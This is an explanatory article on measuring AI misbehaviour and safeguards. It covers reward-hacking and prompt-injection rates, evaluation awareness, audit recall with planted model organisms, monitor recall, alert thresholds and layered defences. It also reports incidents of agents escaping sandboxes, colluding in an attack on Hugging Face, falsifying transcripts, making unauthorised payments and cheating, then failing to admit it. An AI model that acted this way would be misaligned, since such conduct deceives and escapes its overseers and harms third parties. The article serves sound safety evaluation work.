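In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One covers reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports that reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% of the time. An outside comparison is valuable because most public figures on model safety come from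 the developers.

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, which counts cheating, and Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1% on Anthropic's, which counts sandbox escapes, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Neither is the model's general misbehaviour rate, because any such rate depends on the situations chosen for the test.

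The definition of cheating also varies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any shortcut to the goal that goes outside the bounds of the task or breaks a stated rule. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and in some cases guessed. A simple cheating rate would count a guess and an attack on an unrelated computer equally.

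AISI found that more capable models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. It attributes the differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers trained the models, which suggests that training could reduce cheating. When asked, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so a developer that relied on self-reports would miss at least half the cases.

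Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. This tests whether an agent keeps working for its user, but the results don't belong in a misbehaviour rate because the model is under attack. Within 15 attacks, attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

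The limit of 15 attacks matters, as the number of tries does for jailbreaks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, a 94.3% chance of at least one success within 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.16%. An agent that reads thousands of web pages a day could meet far more than 15 attacks.

A model that rarely misbehaves can also still pose a high risk. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview calls it the best aligned model the company had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The report compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the guide leads harder climbs. A model that misbehaves a tenth as often per task as its predecessor but does a hundred times as many tasks will misbehave ten times as much in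 total, and it may have access to more important systems.

A model can have the best average and still behave badly in a particular setting. When an outside partner placed an early version of Mythos Preview in the middle of an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage, the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic points out that the testers had written the earlier sabotage themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the model would start sabotage on its own.

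### How many trials a comparison needs

Mythos 5.2 failed in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, which is roughly 56 and 59 failures in about 1,800 scenarios each. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three failures. The margin of error on the 3.1% is about 0.8 percentage points either way.

Statisticians usually plan a comparison so that it has a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent trials that each model then needs is approximately

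*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, this gives 7.85 × 0.06195 ÷ 0.000004, or about 120,000 trials per model. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of trials. Applied to Anthropic's sandbox results, it gives:

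| Model | Rate | Trials per model to tell it from Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | about 120,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | about 1,500 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | about 50 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | about 20 |

The formula is rough for the smallest numbers, but the difference between 39% and 3.1% is clear without much statistics. Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios were enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Sonnet 5.5, but far too few to distinguish it from Opus 5.5.

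Testers can detect a difference between two models with fewer scenarios if they give both models the same ones and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose both models fail in the same 3.0% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 alone fails in another 0.1%, and Opus 5.5 alone fails in another 0.3%. The rates are still 3.1% and 3.3%, but the shared failures no longer add noise, so about 8,000 scenarios would be enough to detect the difference. A developer can make this comparison from its own records, but outsiders can't because they see only the two percentages.

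Repeated runs of the same scenario cause the opposite problem, since each adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. One failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran its scenarios several times. If it ran each one 20 times, Astra cheated in 4 of 500 runs, and all four could have come from a single scenario. If they did, the rate without that scenario would have been zero. The 25 scenarios are enough to show that Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash behave very differently, but they may be too few to rank Gemini 3.8 Flash against Grok 4.7.

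### When the test finds no failures

If a model doesn't misbehave in any trial of a safety test, the result puts an upper limit on its misbehaviour rate, just as FAR.AI's unsuccessful search put one on the share of working jailbreaks. At 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials without misbehaviour put it at about 1%.

A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't tell from 300 clean trials. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about 3 million clean trials, which is feasible for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take an agent a day.

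The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have 30 trials rather than 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. The limit also applies only to situations like those tested, so 300 coding tasks without misbehavior are no evidence about how the model will behave when someone tells it to shut down.

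Real use provides many more trials. Suppose a developer's agents do 100,000 tasks a day and one task in a million ends in a particular serious failure. The developer would need about 3 million tasks, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If its monitor catches only half of them, it would need 60 days. Waiting for the first case is a poor way to find a failure that might cause a catastrophe, so OpenAI has auditors search for the most consequential failures instead.

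### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). The figure comes from AISI's work for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make agents open to oversight are weakening.

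A model may consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently. Published figures on evaluation awareness count different steps in this process. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in September 2025 the model said it suspected a test, or refused to answer because of that suspicion, about 13% of the time. Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this was more common in tests of the behaviour that matters most, such as resisting shutdown.

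For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to count only cases where evaluation awareness affected a decision. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly any sign of awareness was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such a connection was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether to adjust the misbehaviour rate up or down, or by how much.

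Tests may underestimate how often a model misbehaves, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and misbehaves in only 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of the runs that it takes for real work. Testers would measure 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, while the rate in real use could be 5%. Running the test a hundred times as often would make the 0.6% estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

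Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar real cases. Models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and thinks that what a model believes the test is for partly explains it. For example, a model that thinks a test measures skill might treat a warning as an obstacle to get round. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use too.

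A model can justify bad behaviour by reasoning that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software through real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

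Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the model can be mistaken about whether it is in one. A developer that discarded every failure in which the model suspected a test would have discarded the behaviour that endangered real people. It would also have to discard the runs without misbehaviour in which the model had the same suspicion, which might leave almost no runs for Mythos 5.2.

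Test awareness also makes it hard to tell why a rate has fallen. In Anthropic's sandbox, the rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If better training caused the whole drop, its effectiveness under the formula would be 1 − (3.1 ÷ 39), or about 92%. But Mythos 5.2 is also more likely than earlier models to suspect that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being tested.

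One of the two main ways researchers reduce the problem is to make tests more realistic. AISI improved its testing software until models could no longer reliably distinguish real user tasks from the same kind of task run in that software. But when asked, the models could still reliably distinguish alignment tests from ordinary harmless use, because the tasks themselves gave the tests away. That is harder to fix. In real use, an agent rarely finds an unguarded password just when its task has become impossible, so the coincidence suggests a test.

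The other approach is to find the internal patterns of activity that accompany the model's thought "this is a test", suppress them, and run the test again. If misbehaviour rises, the model's awareness of being tested was probably reducing it. With Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, but little effect on deception or the pursuit of power.

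This comes closest to the estimate that cheema asks for, since it gives both a direction and a rough size. But nobody knows how completely the suppression works. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved badly only when it believed a situation was real. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

### How much a clean result is worth

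The AI safety researcher Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that a clean test result is evidence only to the extent that the test would have caught a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals or habits conflict with what its developer intended.

The argument can be put into numbers. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are misaligned, so that before any test the chance that a given model is misaligned is 5%. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm. If its recall is 60%, it catches 30 of the 50 and lets 20 through, along with all 950 good models. The chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned is then 20 ÷ 970, or about 2.1%. If recall is 95%, only 2.5 misaligned models get through on average, and the chance is 2.5 ÷ 952.5, or about 0.3%. In general, where *q* is the chance before the test,

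chance after a clean result = *q*(1 − recall) ÷ [*q*(1 − recall) + (1 − *q*)]

If the test's recall is zero, the answer stays at the original 5%, however many scenarios it contained. More trials help with the rare-event limit but not with this problem, because they reduce uncertainty about how a model behaves in the test without making the test better at catching a model that behaves well only there.

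False alarms have little effect on the result of a clean test, but they matter more when a model fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned and a test catches 60% of them. If the test never flagged a good model, a model that passed would have a 2.1% chance of being misaligned. If it wrongly flagged 10% of good models, that chance would rise only to 2.3%. But only 30 of the 125 models it flagged would be misaligned, so a developer should investigate a failure before acting on it.

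A second test helps only if it catches misbehaving models that the first one missed. If it also has 60% recall and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, it catches 12 of the remaining 20, and the chance that a model that passes both tests misbehaves falls from about 2.1% to 8 ÷ 958, or about 0.8%. But if those 20 passed because they can tell they are being tested, they will probably pass the second test too, and the chance stays near 2.1%. For the same reason, forty similar tests may give a developer little more evidence than one.

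The 5% is a judgement, and people who disagree about it will disagree about the result. Researchers can test recall, however, by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether the people or programs auditing it detect the misbehaviour. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

By April 2026 Anthropic had run four such exercises on its own audits. The audits caught the misaligned models in all the earlier ones. In one, a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. In a harder case, investigators found a model's hidden flaw, which researchers had worked to make difficult to expose. An automated auditor with no human help identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions.

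In the latest exercise, however, the audit missed the misbehaving model. Researchers had trained it to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never created those conditions. Anthropic replies that its staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger this behaviour, and that its monitoring detected the model. Both points reduce the danger from that particular model, but they don't help much with a flaw whose trigger nobody knows.

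Three successes in four exercises give a crude recall estimate of 75%, at which a clean result would lower a 5% chance of misalignment to 1.3%. But four exercises are so few that the 95% confidence range for recall runs from about 19% to 99%, so the chance of misalignment after a clean result could be anywhere from about 4% to less than 0.1%. This range also holds only if planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones. Researchers choose the flaws they plant, and most of Anthropic's test models were not extensively trained to hide them.

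Recall also depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic distinguishes models whose bad goals show up in many situations from models that behave badly only in a few narrow circumstances. It considers the first kind more dangerous but easier for an audit to find, because more situations bring out the bad behavior. For the second kind, it relies more on monitoring and on having its own staff use a model before release. A single recall figure for all misaligned models would average over these two very different problems.

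Those staff trials are also Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness. The company argues that evaluation awareness can't distort data from real use, because the model's behaviour there is its real behaviour, whatever the model believes. Based on this argument and the experiments on suppressing awareness, Anthropic sees a low risk that awareness has spoiled its conclusions about Mythos Preview. The argument is strongest for situations that come up often in the company's own work. Anthropic concedes that real use is less varied and less hostile than its tests, so it may not bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. The company still depends on audits for those situations.

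New models now arrive so often that Anthropic starts from its argument for the previous model and describes only what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, it judged that greater ability to act covertly weakened parts of the argument, but not enough to change the conclusion. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low but worries that a company can explain away each small change until the original argument no longer holds. Pan's reasoning shows how that could happen. If a series of releases gradually lowered an audit's recall from 95% to 60%, every model could still pass, while the chance that a passing model was misaligned rose from 0.3% to 2.1%.

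## Measuring monitors and layers of protection

If an audit misses a flaw before release, a monitor may still catch the resulting behaviour while the model is running. Developers increasingly depend on monitors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company concluded that closed computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. It now monitors most uses of those models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

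### Scoring a monitor

Like a judge of test responses, a monitor has a recall and a false-alarm rate. Developers also need to know its time to detection (the time between a harmful event and the alert) and its coverage (the share of the model's activity that it checks).

Testers usually calculate recall only for activity that the monitor checks. If a monitor covers 90% of an agent's activity and flags 90% of the harmful events there, it flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all harmful events, assuming they are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity, which they may not be. The Hugging Face break-in began in tests where OpenAI had no monitors for misbehaviour running, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*. High recall elsewhere in the company could not have helped. Developers should report coverage separately for their riskiest activity.

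Someone also has to receive the alert. In October 2026 OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex, its programming agent, but had switched off urgent alerts to staff about that use. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models could wake someone at night. Diario TI reports that OpenAI set these limits because of false alarms.

Time to detection depends partly on how often the monitor runs. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for some long-running work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If checks are 30 minutes apart and harmful events happen at random moments between them, an average of 15 minutes passes before the monitor can detect an event. Average time to detection, like a security team's mean time to detect, also leaves out events that nobody found.

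Staff can be slow to stop a model even when monitors flag a problem quickly. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a critical breach within 30 minutes.

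OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. That speed helps little if staff take two hours to decide. By November, OpenAI had removed the need for a decision in one case, so work now pauses automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions. Of roughly 1,009 alerts, only 9 are real, or about 0.9%. In general, where *b* is the share of all actions that are harmful (the base rate),

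share of alerts that are real = recall × *b* ÷ [recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*)]

In a test where half of all actions were harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. A developer that quoted this figure would give a very misleading impression of the alerts reviewers see in ordinary use.

At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 84 hours, or two working weeks, to check all 1,009 alerts and find the nine harmful actions. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy doesn't show whether the review works. Evaluators need to measure the reviewers' recall as well as the monitor's. If tired reviewers wrongly dismiss three of the nine real alerts, the monitor and reviewers together have a recall of 60%, even though the monitor's recall alone is 90%.

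Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The same monitor might perform like this at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
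| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches about one more harmful action but adds 9,000 false alerts and 750 hours of review. That extra work would be worthwhile to stop an agent from stealing a model's weights, but not to stop it from deleting a temporary file.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm that starts an automatic check uses a little computing power, while one that blocks a user may stop a hospital's security team from fixing a flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely affecting defenders.

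### Cheap checks first

OpenAI reduces the number of alerts that staff see by running checks in stages. Small programs called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them for high recall, accepting many false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, reading the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent reconstructs the cases that still look suspicious and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. The most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model, without the probes.

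Invented numbers show why this helps. Take the same million actions, with 10 harmful ones:

| Stage | Share of harmful cases passed on | Share of harmless cases passed on | Harmful cases left | Harmless cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Reviewing model | 95% | 2% | 9.4 | 200 |
| Investigating agent | 95% | 5% | 8.9 | 10 |

Staff would see about 19 alerts instead of 1,009, and almost half would be real. Overall recall is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 89%, nearly the same as for the single monitor. But every stage can drop a real case, so adding stages never raises recall.

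The main cost of monitoring is computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varied considerably by type of work.

### How to find what a monitor missed

Calculating a monitor's recall requires knowing how many harmful events it missed, but missed events produce no alerts. A monitor that flagged 9 harmful actions has a recall of 90% if it missed one and 9% if it missed 91, and its alert log would be the same in both cases.

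One remedy is to check a random sample of what the monitor let through. OpenAI's reviewing model also checks 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If it finds 3 harmful actions in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in all. This works only for common failures. If the probes missed a single harmful action in a million, there is only a 5% chance that the sample contains it. The check also can't reveal kinds of misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewing model overlook.

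Seeded test cases avoid the problem, as a security team's staged intrusions do. If testers plant 100 harmful transcripts among ordinary ones and the monitor flags 90, its recall on such cases is 90%, with a margin of error from about 83% to 94%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current traffic. Diario TI reports that the company also uses synthetic transcripts but did not publish its detection rates.

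Planted cases can only represent misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. Developers can also tune a monitor to the test without improving it much elsewhere. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol. Keeping some planted cases secret from the monitor's designers would help show how much of an improvement extends beyond the cases they tuned it on.

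Developers can test a monitor by replaying a past incident. OpenAI ran its new monitors on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is good evidence that the new monitors would have caught a repeat of that incident, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a different one, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident. A replay also can't show whether staff would have used the 30 hours well.

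Evaluators can roughly estimate a monitor's recall in real use by checking how many failures found through a separate source it also flagged. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a monitor flags 40 real failures, users' reactions reveal 20, and 10 appear in both groups. The monitor caught half of the failures that users revealed, so its recall may be about 50%, and the total number of failures about 80.

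Such a source exists, at least for ordinary conversations. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond, even when users don't realise anything is wrong. But users and monitors probably both notice obvious failures more often than subtle ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of recall too high.

All of these methods depend on complete records. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for instance in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer with such an archive can run a better monitor over past activity and count what the old one missed.

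### Monitorability

Recall depends on the monitored model as well as the monitor. Monitorability is how easily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI assesses monitorability during training and before release.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the model's reasoning reveals its intentions, but only 50% when its actions are the only evidence. If a developer replaces a model whose reasoning always reveals its intentions with one whose reasoning does so half the time, the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 70%, even though the monitor is the same. Developers therefore can't rely on an old recall figure after changing the model, and need to repeat their seeded tests each time.

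OpenAI has concluded that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to the Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). Taylor and colleagues also found an unfavourable trend. OpenAI proposes that developers should have to meet criteria centred on monitorability before their models pass a first capability limit.

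When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI doesn't change the model's reward or remove the example from training, to avoid teaching the model to hide misbehaviour in its reasoning. This gives up an immediate chance to correct the model to keep the monitor informative.

### OpenAI's four layers

Since any monitor will miss something, developers combine it with other protections, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers:

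- **Alignment:** training the model to behave as its developer intends.
- **Security and sandboxing:** limiting the files, tools and networks that it can reach.
- **Blocking safeguards:** stopping dangerous requests or actions.
- **Monitoring and response:** finding suspicious behaviour, investigating it and intervening.

OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves towards release:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
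|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without internet access. A sandbox limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary surrounds the group of computers. Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to escape these barriers. Once employees use a model for real work, it needs many of the connections that the sandbox removed, so the other layers have to compensate. After public release, investigators can also combine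 evidence from several accounts to find misuse that looks harmless in any one of them.

OpenAI designs the layers so that if one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert someone who can intervene. Before each move to the next stage, it reviews the safety of both the model and its protections to judge whether the layers are strong enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence falls short, the company can pause training or delay a release, as it says it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

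A review like this depends on expert judgement, so two careful groups could reach different conclusions from the same tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out a more demanding aim, the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Such rigour is difficult partly because strong results for each layer don't guarantee a strong result for all of them together.

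### When layers miss the same cases

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. If they never fail on the same case, nothing gets through. The individual miss rates are the same in all three situations, so they can't tell a developer which one it is in. The general formula is

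share missed by both = share missed by layer A × share of those that layer B also misses

Two layers can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some attempts are harder for both to catch. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful attempts are easy to recognise and 100 are hard. Each layer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, which is 45 + 55 = 100 attempts, or 10%. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, both miss 2.25 easy attempts and 30.25 hard ones on average. About 3.3% get through, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying the two overall rates. A third layer of the same kind would cut this to about 1.7%, compared with the 0.1% expected from multiplying all three rates.

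There is little published evidence on how often layers fail together. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, mentions tests in which layered protections failed when attackers designed their prompts against each filter. It also says overlapping layers help. Layers may stop most casual misuse but still fail together against someone who studies them.

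The Hugging Face incident shows another way that several layers can be missing at once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the model's safeguards to test the full extent of its hacking skills. No misbehaviour monitors were running on those tests, so containment was the main protection left, and it failed. Multiplying the layers' usual miss rates would have understated the risk, because the full set of layers wasn't in place.

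Shared technology could have a similar effect. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the same family of models writes the network rules, reviews the transcripts and does the work being reviewed, one blind spot could weaken several layers at once. OpenAI has tried to reduce some shared causes of failure. After the September escape, it added blocks in two independent layers. Control Room also stops the output of OpenAI's most advanced research models if Control Room breaks down.

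The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers assess safety measures both individually and together. Testing each measure separately shows which one is weak, so developers can fix it earlier. Testing them together better reflects realistic use and can expose weaknesses that arise between measures that each work correctly alone. The forum says developers also consider redundancy, or how far the measures back each other up.

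The most useful way to test two layers together is to run one on the cases the other missed. In the example with easy and hard attempts, layer B misses 10% of all attempts but 32.5% of those that got past layer A. Since layer A misses 10%, the share that gets past both is 10% × 32.5%, or 3.25%, rather than 1%. Some of OpenAI's audits could supply a miss rate for cases that got past another layer. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI's auditor agents provoke a failure of alignment, which lets the company test whether its other safeguards would still detect and contain the failure.

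## Incidents and controlled trials as evidence of real effect

A developer can test every layer of protection and still not know how much harm its models cause outside the tests. Incident records and controlled trials provide better evidence of that. In the trials, volunteers attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with and without a model's help. AI incident records contain only failures, which limits their use for comparing safety measures. Researchers could use an insurer's files to compare security controls because those files also included companies that never made a claim.

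### OpenAI's published cases

In early September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. A month later, Forlini (2026) counted 19 cases on the company's disclosure page, most from May or June, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

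In every such case, training failed to make the model behave as intended. The reports are more useful as evidence about the other safety measures. In June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The website's access controls failed, and so did an automated grader, which marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Such a mistake during training can have lasting effects. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that fails to detect a cheat also rewards it, making the cheat more likely next time.

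In another June case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, which is the kind of sign a monitor can detect, but OpenAI discovered the payment only in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Developers use similar graders to measure misbehaviour, so a misbehaving grader could also corrupt their metrics.

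OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

### What failed at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of these incidents, because outsiders examined it. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

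The agreed scope of METR's work excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The evidence on which protections failed therefore comes from the company itself, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Safety measure | During the break-in | What OpenAI concluded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | In place, but agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws | It needed stronger isolation |
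| Instructions and software that surround the public models | Not in use | They can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Automatic review of actions | Not in use | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests | The current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
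| Escalation by staff | A team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know what they meant | Some early signs should have triggered a faster response |

The break-in shows that OpenAI's staff did not pass on a warning they already had. The sandbox was the only technical protection in the table that was running, so the break-in alone is not evidence of how well the others work.

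The 100-fold reduction, an effectiveness of at least 99%, is better evidence because OpenAI compared the models' behaviour with and without the production setup. But OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far, and it built the test around a failure it already knew about. Even a 99% reduction would leave about 7 of 700 attackers, and the July attack grew partly because agents recruited one another.

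METR's evidence also has limits. Its investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

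### Why case counts are not rates

The break-in could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and 700 would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1.4% of 50,000. But among the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. These rates differ because their denominators differ, and most published incidents don't include a denominator.

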